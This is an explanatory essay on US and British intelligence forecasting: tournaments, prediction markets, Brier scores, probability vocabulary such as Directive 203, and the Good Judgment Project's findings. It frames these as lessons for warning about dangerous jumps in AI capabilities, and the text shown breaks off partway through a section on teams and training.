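# What intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments teach about warning of dangerous AI capabilities

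## What is strategic warning, and how is a forecast scored?

Strategic warning is notice of a serious threat that reaches decision-makers early enough for them to change policy or prepare. It has been a central job of American intelligence since the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and for most of that time analysts have read the evidence, formed a view and explained it in prose. Between 2010 and 2020 the US intelligence community, a federation of 18 agencies and offices, also sponsored forecasting tournaments, in which people or teams give probabilities for the same questions and organisers score them on the outcomes. Thousands of volunteers took part in public, while officials with security clearances traded on a market inside a classified network. The main sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the community's research arm.

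These methods might apply to a threat governments now face, a jump in the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI). A capability jump is a rise in what AI systems can do that is well above the recent trend, or that crosses a threshold defined in advance as dangerous. A government that learns of such a jump only after the system is in use has had no strategic warning. Whether a crowd of forecasters could have provided that warning depends on what warning requires and what a forecasting score measures, and the two do not fully match.

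### Warning, estimates and the clock

The 2017 handbook of the Defense Warning Network, the Pentagon's formal warning apparatus, sorted warnings by the time left to respond (Proctor, *The Warning Renaissance*, 2024). Strategic warning comes months to years ahead, for example when political and economic tension between two states is rising. Operational warning comes days to weeks ahead, for example when one state moves its forces forward. Tactical warning comes hours ahead or less, for example when troops are already crossing the border. Other writers define strategic warning differently. The intelligence scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon put it at six months to two years ahead, while Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the classic Cold War handbook on warning, tied it to a judgement that the enemy has probably decided to use force.

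Proctor would drop the strategic and tactical labels, partly because fixed time spans mislead. An army may take months to prepare an attack, but a response to an emerging technology can require research and budget decisions years in advance. This is a good objection, and it is why the definition above gives no number of months. Under that definition, a warning is early enough if it leaves time for the response the threat requires.

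Warning also differs from an ordinary intelligence estimate, which sets out what is most likely. *Perspectives and Opportunities in Intelligence for U.S. Leaders* (Weinbaum, Parachini and colleagues, 2018) quotes a memo in which Robert Gates, who led the CIA in the early 1990s, drew this distinction. He described warning as "to sound an alarm", with urgency and a possible need for action, and treated it as a separate function from keeping policymakers informed. Much of the literature that Proctor reviews goes further, holding that warning analysts should attend to what is possible over what is probable and that they have to persuade someone. An analyst can therefore correctly judge a coup unlikely and still need to warn the president, because a one-in-ten chance of a disaster may justify preparations that a one-in-ten chance of an inconvenience would not.

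### How warning fails

Sometimes analysts have no usable signal, because nobody collected the relevant fact or because nobody picked it out from the many irrelevant ones. Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor made the second problem famous as one of "signals" and "noise". Analysts can also miss a signal when change is slow. Proctor describes a "creep of normalcy", in which analysts get used to a worsening situation and stop noticing how much it has changed, and gives the CIA's performance before the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979 as an example.

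In other cases analysts see the threat but decision-makers don't believe them. Henry Kissinger, as national security adviser, reputedly told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Jack Davis, a veteran CIA analyst quoted by Weinbaum and colleagues, saw a trade-off between timeliness and credibility, because an analyst who waits for hard evidence will usually be late, and one who warns without it may not be convincing. Repeated false alarms also make the next one easier to dismiss.

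Decision-makers also sometimes accept a warning but respond inadequately or not at all. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 shows how hard it can be to tell these failures apart, even afterwards. According to Weinbaum and colleagues, intelligence agencies said they had given warning, and some of their officials complained that policymakers had failed to heed it. Some policymakers replied that the warning had come too late to guide action, or that the available responses were politically or operationally unworkable. The same dispute followed the Islamic State's capture of Mosul and China's construction in the South China Sea.

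Better forecasts would fix only some of this. A source with a published record of accuracy might be easier to believe, but it can't create a policy option where none exists. The United States also hasn't settled who should be responsible for warning. It created a National Intelligence Officer for Warning in 1979 and abolished the post in 2011, on the theory that warning is every analyst's responsibility. Critics replied that this left nobody accountable for it.

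Still, some consumers of intelligence have asked for numbers. In 1973 Kissinger described policymaking as a matter of complicated bets about the future and wished for "estimates of the relevant betting odds" (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021, *How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future*).

### Two ways to get the odds from a crowd

Aggregation, which means combining many people's probabilities into one, can improve a forecast for two reasons. Different people know different things, so pooling their judgements brings scattered information together. People also make errors, and these partly cancel when they are not all in the same direction.

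In a prediction market, participants trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so anyone can read the price as a probability. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, give the example of a share that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election. At a price of $0.30, the market puts the chance at about 30 percent. A trader who believes the chance is 40 percent expects to gain ten cents per share at that price, so they buy, which pushes the price up. Traders who think the chance is below 30 percent sell, which pushes the price down. Markets that use play money can work too.

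In the classic design traders deal only with each other, and on an obscure question a would-be buyer may find no seller. The economist Robin Hanson proposed an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and adjusts it by formula. For a share that pays $100, the price of "yes" is

$100 × e^(Y/b) ÷ (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)),

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought so far, and b is a constant that sets how far each purchase moves the price. With b at 250, the value in the tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, a purchase of 100 "yes" shares on a new question moves the price from $50 to $59.87. One person with information can therefore shift the forecast without waiting for a counterparty.

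In a prediction poll, forecasters state probabilities directly instead of trading, and a formula combines them. Suppose one forecaster says 40 percent and another says 10 percent. A plain average gives 25 percent. If the organisers give the first forecaster three times the weight because she has the better record, the combined forecast becomes 32.5 percent. Once the question closes, the organisers score each forecaster's own probability and can use those scores to set the weights next time.

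### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by announcing something other than what they believed. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

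If a forecaster gives an event an 80 percent chance and it happens, the gap between forecast and outcome is 0.2 and the score is 0.2², or 0.04. If it does not happen, the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.8², or 0.64, a penalty sixteen times as large.

Scores in the version just given run from 0 to 1. Brier's original formula adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes", so on a yes-or-no question its scores are exactly double and run from 0 to 2. Both versions are in use, and Atanasov and colleagues use the 0-to-2 scale.

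| Forecast | What happens | Score, 0-to-1 scale | Score, 0-to-2 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | The event happens | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 80 percent | The event does not happen | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 50 percent | Either | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100 percent | The event does not happen | 1.00 | 2.00 |

A Brier score therefore means very little without its scale, since 0.25 is what a forecaster who always says 50 percent earns on one scale and a respectable result on the other.

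The formula meets Brier's aim because forecasters score best on average when they report the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 80 percent and considers announcing some other number, p. On the 0-to-1 scale, her expected score is 0.8(1 − p)² + 0.2p². This is lowest, and therefore best, when p is 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Announcing 100 percent would raise it to 0.20, and announcing 50 percent would raise it to 0.25.

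The timing of a correct forecast also matters for warning. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the tournament organisers scored each forecaster for every day a question was open, carried the last forecast forward on days without an update, and averaged the daily scores. If a question is open for 100 days and the event happens, a forecaster who says 20 percent for the first 50 days and 90 percent afterwards averages 0.325 on the 0-to-1 scale. A forecaster who moves from 20 to 90 percent after 10 days gets a better average, 0.073. Daily scoring therefore rewards early warning, but only if it is given while the question is open.

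### Calibration, discrimination and base rates

A single average score doesn't distinguish between different kinds of skill. One is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80 percent likely, about 80 percent of them happen. Brier checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance was below 20 percent, it rained 7 percent of the time, which is about right, but when the stated chance was 80 percent or more, it rained only half the time.

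But anyone who knows the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen, can be well calibrated. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, and a person with no ability to tell one day from another would have done best by saying 30 percent every time. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. They lack discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the things that go on to happen than to the things that don't.

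The Brier score combines the two in a simple sum:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination.

Uncertainty depends only on the base rate. If it rains on 30 percent of days, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21 on the 0-to-1 scale. Ana says 30 percent every day and scores 0.21. Ben sorts the days into two equal groups and says 60 percent for one and zero for the other, and it does rain that often in each. His discrimination lowers his score by 0.09, to 0.12. Carl sorts the days exactly as Ben does but says 100 percent for the wetter group. His overconfidence adds a calibration error of 0.08, so he scores 0.20, only slightly better than Ana. Anyone with Carl's record can easily correct his forecasts by lowering his numbers, but nobody can turn Ana's forecasts into Ben's, because hers don't separate wetter days from drier ones. In the tournament data of Atanasov and colleagues,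 the best forecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination.

Rare events are hard to score this way, and the threats that matter most for warning tend to be rare. Suppose that one question in a hundred ends in "yes". A forecaster who always answers zero scores 0.01, and one who always gives the base rate of 1 percent scores 0.0099. Both scores look much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent, but neither forecaster has warned anybody. A forecaster who put the right question at 50 percent and the rest at zero would score 0.0025, a gain that is easy to overlook in a table of averages. The logarithmic score, which Atanasov and colleagues used as a check on their Brier results, gives minus infinity to a forecaster who assigns zero to something that happens. No scoring rule, however, can provide a base rate for something without precedent, and Weinbaum and colleagues count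 alerting policymakers to things "rarely, if ever" seen before among the inherent difficulties of warning.

### Questions that someone can settle

A forecast can't be scored until someone declares the outcome. A resolvable question names an event, a deadline and a way of deciding what happened, and its possible answers must cover every case without overlapping. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) mentions a question from a British government tournament about whether China will invade Taiwan by a particular date. That wording includes a deadline, but "invade" still needs a definition. The question writer has to decide whether a naval blockade counts, or a landing on one of the small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, and whose report will determine the answer. "Will relations across the strait deteriorate?" is closer to what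 a minister wants to know, but two honest judges could answer it differently.

Warnings are hard to score this way. In a passage that Proctor cites, Grabo described a warning as a hypothesis that "can neither be confirmed nor refuted until it is too late". A successful warning can also worsen the forecaster's score. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an invasion at 60 percent, the government believes the forecast and deters the attack, and the question resolves as "no". The forecaster receives 0.36, which is worse than the 0.0025 given to a complacent colleague who said 5 percent. Tournament organisers can accept this problem because their volunteers rarely change events, but a warning system is meant to change them.

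### The main programmes

- **2003:** The Policy Analysis Market, a Pentagon plan for public trading on political events in the Middle East, ended before trading began.
- **2010–2020:** The Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM) ran on a classified US network with play money.
- **2011–2015:** Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), IARPA's public tournament programme, posed about 100 to 150 questions a year to research teams, according to Horowitz, in *Good judgment in forecasting international affairs and an invitation for season 3*.
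- **2013–2015:** Forecasting Science and Technology (ForeST), another IARPA programme, funded SciCast, a public market for questions about science and technology.
- **2018:** IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition began testing systems that combined human forecasters with software.
- **2019:** IARPA's FOCUS, short for Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings, began testing judgements about how events would have gone under different conditions.
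- **2020:** The British government launched the website of Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting tournament for civil servants, diplomats, police and intelligence officers, in April.

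## How do intelligence agencies state their judgements, and did reform improve them?

Forecasters in the tournaments gave numerical probabilities, which American intelligence analysts have mostly avoided. Analysts usually write that an event is "likely" or "unlikely", and since the early 1950s a few people inside the agencies have tried to define such words precisely. Their efforts are part of the history of analytic tradecraft, the rules and techniques analysts use to reach and word their judgements.

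### Kent's table of odds

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint report, called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board that oversaw these estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised, because he and his colleagues had taken it to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

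Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer, first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each. They soon decided that neither the evidence nor the English language could support eleven grades, so they started again by choosing five levels of probability and then giving each a phrase. "Almost certain" meant 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant 75, give or take 12. Below these came "chances about even" (50), "probably not" (30) and "almost certainly not" (7). They reserved "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and they banned modifiers on it, which ruled out "serious possibility".

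Some colleagues laughed at the table and others opposed it. Kent called his opponents the "poets" and his own side the "mathematicians". The poets thought that fixed definitions gave language a false precision, and Kent conceded their best point, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and on printing the table in every estimate. When the CIA later republished Kent's essay, it added a note that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

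Kent observed in a footnote to the essay that a 30 percent chance of something important is highly significant, but the table turns it into "improbable" or "unlikely". This is a serious problem for warning because those words sound reassuring. Vague wording can also make a chance sound higher than intended. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30 percent chance of success and told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy understood this to mean the odds were good, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues.

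### The Pentagon tries percentages

In the 1970s the pressure for numbers came from readers. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman complained repeatedly that they couldn't tell how far to trust the reports. Their allies included two directors of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own analytic service. General Daniel Graham had worked under Kent, and General Samuel Wilson wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs what happened next from declassified files and interviews.

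In January 1976 the DIA began printing a percentage beside selected judgements to show how probable each was, and a letter from A to C to show the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then asked 750 readers for their opinion. Of the 128 who replied, most liked the percentages but few liked the letters. That July the agency dropped the letters and put percentages on every major judgement in one of its main report series.

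The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably in some form for another two years. Marchio found no definitive explanation for its end, but he counts the loss of its sponsors among the most important causes. A White House committee that had pushed for numbers closed in 1976, Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson left seven months later. Wilson's successor had already doubted that analysts could state uncertainty explicitly or that it would be useful to do so. Few readers seem to have objected. A CIA study in April 1977, based on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, found little concern about words such as "probably".

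The DIA had asked its readers whether they liked the percentages, and only about one in six answered. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote some of the reports, told Marchio that the agency had failed to track the percentages' accuracy consistently. Without a record of accuracy, the mathematicians had no evidence to defend the practice once its patrons had gone.

### From the Iraq estimate to Directive 203

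Agencies occasionally returned to numbers, and at least four National Intelligence Estimates between 1992 and 1994 gave odds for key judgements, but words remained the norm. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons stated, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas and sarin, and "We judge" that the main parts of its biological weapons programme were active. Such verbs show that a judgement is uncertain, but not how uncertain. The United States invaded Iraq the following spring, and searchers did not find the weapons.

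That failure and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to pass the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, which required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. In 2005 the commission that investigated the Iraq estimate called for routine ways of quantifying uncertainty. National Intelligence Estimates soon included a box explaining their vocabulary, and in 2007 the intelligence community adopted its first common rules for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203. Marchio reports that officials also drafted a standard for assigning probabilities, but that it never became policy.

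The Office of the Director of National Intelligence introduced a fixed scale in the directive's second version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven steps, each with a percentage range and two permitted terms. Later amendments dealt with training and with the official who hears analysts' complaints, and did not change the scale. The Federation of American Scientists' list, FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, still showed the January 2015 version in July 2026. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes a similar British scale, the Probability Yardstick.

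| US terms | US range (percent) | British term | British range (percent, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5 | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5 |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20 | Highly unlikely | 10–20 |
| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45 | Unlikely | 25–35 |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55 | Realistic possibility | 40 to below 50 |
| Likely; probable | 55–80 | Likely or probable | 55–75 |
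| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95 | Highly likely | 80–90 |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99 | Almost certain | 95 to below 100 |

Adjacent American ranges share endpoints, so a 20 percent chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps, so an analyst who believes the chance is exactly 50 percent has no term for it. The scales also use different terms for some probabilities, such as 40 percent, which is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British phrase breaks Kent's rule against modifying "possible". The British government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and it fears that readers would take a figure such as 55 percent as more precise than it is.

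Both systems separate likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, while confidence is how sound the basis for that judgement is. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two.

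Analysts haven't always used the scale. The intelligence community's January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a guide to fourteen probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues point out that none of them appears in its key judgements, which use "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls working on thousands of assessments, of which "a tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. This is one person's memory, but it fits the 2017 example.

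The 2004 act and the directive also set up regular reviews of finished reports. Reviewers grade each report on standards such as how well it describes its sources, considers alternatives and explains its uncertainty. The standards also include "accurate judgments", but in practice the reviews assess how analysts work, and a report can follow every rule and still be wrong. No one has published a comparison of the accuracy of US estimates before and after the reforms. The best evidence on whether the new wording helps comes from the tournaments.

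### What is lost when a number becomes a word

Friedman and colleagues analyzed 888,328 numerical forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015. The forecasters belonged to the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won IARPA's ACE tournament. The researchers replaced each number with the midpoint of the verbal category it fell into and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

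A forecast of 72 percent counts as "likely" on the directive's scale and becomes 67.5 percent. The researchers treated low, moderate and high confidence as a scale of three equal steps, on which the same forecast becomes 83.3 percent. They treated "we assess" and similar verbs as a scale of two steps, on which it becomes 75 percent.

| Forecasters | Directive 203's seven steps | Three confidence levels | Two steps ("we assess") |
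|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

The figures show how much the Brier score worsened on average, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are roughly the top 2 percent of the project's participants.

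By this measure, the style of the Iraq estimate loses a great deal of information, while the seven steps of Directive 203 lose less than 1 percent for most forecasters. Friedman and colleagues stress that even this small loss is statistically reliable, but the more striking result is how much of the larger loss the directive avoids, at least when analysts use its terms and readers know the ranges. This result also counts against a proposal in The Cipher Brief by a former analyst, who wants to replace the seven steps with four because he finds seven too fine to use. Four would probably lose more information than seven, so the proposal makes sense only if analysts would use the simpler scale much more often.

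The huge percentages for superforecasters can mislead, because their scores were already close to zero. A forecaster who gives a 2 percent chance to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 3 percent, the midpoint of "remote", raises the score to 0.0009, which is more than double but only 0.0005 higher.

The study has other limits. It did not randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers. The average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, so the results may not hold for judgements about the next five years. The study also assumed that readers take each word to mean the midpoint of its range. In practice, readers differ widely over what a report implies, so using words probably loses more accuracy than the study calculated.

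After the researchers allowed for overall accuracy, an hour's training in probability and work in a team both predicted who could make fine distinctions, but education and scores on a numeracy test did not. The researchers also divided the probability scale into seven equal steps and rounded each forecast to the middle of its step. In the lowest step, below about 14 percent, rounding improved the typical forecaster's median score by 0.5 percent but made the superforecasters' median score 32 percent worse. The exact value of a small probability is therefore informative when it comes from a very good forecaster, but may suggest more precision than is justified when it comes from an ordinary one.

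### A risk that quadruples inside one word

This is awkward for warnings of rare disasters. Suppose analysts put the chance of a biological attack in the coming year at 1 percent in January and 4 percent in June. Both figures fall in the lowest step of Directive 203, so the analysts would call the attack "remote" in both reports, even though their estimate had quadrupled. British analysts would use "remote chance" both times.

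The probability of an attack has quadrupled, from 1 percent in January to 4 percent in June. If an attack would do $100 billion of damage and a $2 billion programme would prevent it, the programme is not worth its price in January, when the expected loss is $1 billion, but it is in June, when the expected loss is $4 billion. Meanwhile, a different risk that rises from 19 to 21 percent changes its label from "very unlikely" to "unlikely", although it has barely grown.

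Average accuracy scores barely reflect the problem. If the true chance is 4 percent and the reader takes "remote" to mean 3 percent, the expected Brier score is worse by only 0.0001. So even though the seven steps in the rounding study worsened accuracy scores only slightly, they may still be a poor guide for a reader who has to decide whether to prepare for a catastrophe.

An analyst can get around this. The directive requires reports to explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones, so the June report could add that the chance, though still remote, is four times what it was in January. Kent likewise recommended using a few more words to deal with his 30 percent problem. But this works only if the analyst has a number in mind and thinks the change is worth mentioning.

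### Do structured techniques improve the judgement itself?

The reforms tried to improve analysts' reasoning as well as their wording. Directive 203 requires analysts to use techniques that expose bias and to weigh alternative explanations. The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item fits each explanation. Troops near a border fit both an exercise and an invasion, so they don't help the analyst choose between them, but field hospitals stocked with fresh blood count against an exercise. The analyst then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, which is meant to counter the habit of collecting support for a favourite explanation.

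The few controlled tests of ACH are not encouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem for which the correct probabilities were known. Half had just learned ACH and used it, while the other half had no such training and worked as they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Those probabilities were also more coherent, meaning that they came closer to adding up to 100 percent across a full set of alternatives. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that analysts trained in ACH didn't follow all of its steps, and found mixed evidence on whether it reduced bias.

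The 2018 experiment used an artificial problem and 50 people, so it can't settle whether ACH ever helps. ACH may still help a reviewer see how an analyst reached a conclusion. The experiment also tested a statistical remedy that didn't require analysts to think differently. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 percent.

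A more recent opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that AI tools can now test competing hypotheses at scale, which used to take analysts a great deal of time. It also warns that tradecraft could become a "performative" exercise. Speed would remove the main practical objection to ACH, but someone would still have to show that the faster version produces more accurate judgements.

### Can anyone score an analyst?

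Agencies could find out which habits help by scoring their own reports for accuracy. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) wrote that the US intelligence community had no known system for doing this at the time. They also set out the usual objections to such scoring and answered them.

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the aim of scoring is to evaluate the analyst, whose calibration an agency can check across many different crises. They agree that nobody can check whether the chance of a one-time crisis was really 60 percent. Many scholars and officials have argued that intelligence questions are unique, but in their view uniqueness even strengthens the case for scoring. If the same question kept coming back, an agency could use the past frequency and would hardly need an analyst's judgement.

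Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A perfect forecaster of coin tosses gets a Brier score of 0.25, while a perfect forecaster of whether the top card in a shuffled deck is an ace gets about 0.07, even though the second is no more skilful. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore recommend comparing only people who work on similar problems.

This answer is less convincing for rare events. If 100 separate threats each have a 4 percent chance of happening, there is about a 9 percent chance that at most one of them happens, in which case the record would look as though the true figure were 1 percent. To distinguish 4 percent from 1 percent reliably, an agency would need several hundred comparable judgements, which it will never have for the gravest threats. Scoring can establish that an analyst is good at ordinary questions, but a policymaker must still decide how far to trust that analyst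 on extraordinary ones.

The worry about false precision is more an objection to publishing numbers than to scoring judgements. An agency could leave its reports in words and count how often "unlikely" events happen, or have analysts record a percentage for internal use. Canadian researchers have scored real intelligence reports by converting their words into numbers. Scoring would need only a very small office. In 1969 the CIA official Abbot Smith guessed that a full check of nearly twenty years of estimates would mean reading at least 25,000 judgements, or about five for each working day of that period.

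The fear of blame is harder to answer. The sociologist Rob Johnston observed of the agencies that a programme to improve performance implies that performance needs improving. Few institutions welcome that implication. Friedman and Zeckhauser think scoring would, on balance, protect analysts. Congress already judges analysts by their most visible failures, as it did in hearings after the Arab uprisings of 2011. An analyst with a long record of good forecasts could show that one bad miss was an exception.

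A good record protects analysts only if their superiors care about it. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that a campaign of firings and revoked security clearances is teaching American intelligence officers to keep quiet. Where superiors punish unwelcome conclusions, a definite number is easier to hold against an analyst than a vague phrase. Friedman and Zeckhauser note that an agency could score teams or whole divisions instead of individuals. This would expose each analyst less, but also give them less to learn from.

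## How did the forecasting tournaments produce accurate forecasts?

IARPA avoided the problem of blame by scoring volunteers, who had no intelligence careers to lose. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes earlier research in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), the call for proposals that launched ACE, cited evidence that combining many independent judgements gives better forecasts than individual experts or committees do. It added that a plain average of those judgements was very hard to improve on, which is what ACE competitors had to try to do.

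### A contest to beat the average

Five research teams entered. IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)* lists two universities among the prime contractors, George Mason University and the University of California, Berkeley. The other three were research and engineering companies, though many accounts call all five university teams. IARPA gave every team the same questions, but each team recruited its own volunteers and chose how to question them and combine their answers. The number of questions that resolved ranged from 85 in the first season to 147 in the third. Good Authority lists some of them, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012 and how low the price of Brent crude oil would fall over the winter.

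Every day the teams sent their combined probabilities to an independent evaluator, according to *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a US government case study. The evaluator compared their Brier scores with the score of a simple average of a control group's forecasts. IARPA wanted the teams to beat that average by 20 percent in the first year, 35 percent in the second, 50 percent in the third and more than 50 percent in the fourth. IARPA also barred the teams from paying volunteers for accuracy.

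The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. It began with 2,246 participants, as Mellers, Ungar and colleagues report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). All had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. Most were American men. Each received a $150 gift certificate, later $250, for a season's work, regardless of the accuracy of their forecasts.

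The Good Judgment Project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, according to figures that Kokotajlo (2019) quotes in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. These percentages appear to be reductions in the Brier score, so if the control group had scored 0.40, a 60 percent margin would mean a score of 0.16. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that IARPA stopped funding the other four teams after the second year, while the project went on competing against benchmarks and intelligence analysts. In *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015) gives no exact margins for the last two years, but he says that the project exceeded IARPA's fourth-year target in every year.

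Within the project, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions and compared their scores. These experiments are better evidence about methods than the project's margin of about 40 percent over the other teams, because four of the five teams had difficulty finding and keeping enough volunteers. Tetlock himself attributed his rivals' results to mismanagement, not a lack of expertise.

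### Less than an hour of training

In the first year, some volunteers took an online lesson in probability, some took a lesson in building scenarios, and some took neither. Each lesson lasted about 45 minutes. The scenario lesson taught people to imagine more possible futures and to keep their probabilities consistent. The probability lesson taught them to start from a comparison class, meaning a set of similar past events, and to average any estimates they could find from polls, models and experts. It also warned them about overconfidence and other common errors.

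Both lessons improved accuracy, and the probability lesson helped more. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improved accuracy by about 10 percent. The effect was modest, but it lasted through a forecasting season of eight to ten months, which is unusual for such a short course. The researchers later merged the two lessons, and Kokotajlo reports that training helped in all four years. When volunteers recorded which of the lesson's principles they had used for a forecast, only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better results.

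A question from September 2011 shows how the method works and where it fails. IARPA asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The project's best forecasters began at roughly 20 percent, because such incidents had occurred in about that share of past four-month periods, and lowered their forecasts as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on a scale from 0 (best) to 2 (worst), about the same as a constant forecast of 15 percent would have scored. Untrained people working alone did slightly better, at 1.31.

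One miss doesn't discredit the method, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen one time in five. But the forecasters could only learn from a comparison class how often such clashes occur. It contained nothing about that particular fisherman, so no one could have used it in early December to warn of this clash.

### Do teams help or hurt?

Forecasters who talk to each other may start making the same errors, which averaging can't cancel, so before the tournament there was a good statistical argument for keeping them apart. The project therefore compared people who worked alone, people who worked alone but could see the distribution of the crowd's forecasts, and people who worked in online teams of up to 25.

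Teams were the most accurate, and people who could not see anyone else's forecasts were the least accurate. Team members shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more tended to forecast slightly better. Tetlock thought groupthink was not much of a threat because the teams met only online and had no leader. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* analysed the teams' conversations and found that more cooperative teams did better, as did teams that reasoned explicitly about probabilities.

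The table gives average Brier scores of individual forecasters in the second year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
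| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The first column matters most for warning. Untrained people working alone scored barely better than a coin toss (0.50) in the first week of a question, and most of their later improvement probably came from news that arrived in the meantime. Working in teams improved accuracy from the start. Training added little for people already in teams, except midway through a question.

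Other researchers have challenged these results. Volunteers could choose which questions to answer and when, so a forecaster could look skilful by picking easy questions or by waiting until the outcome was nearly certain. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein et al., 2024) reanalysed the first two years with a statistical model that separates these choices from ability. In the best-fitting models, the effects of teams and training shrank, disappeared or reversed.

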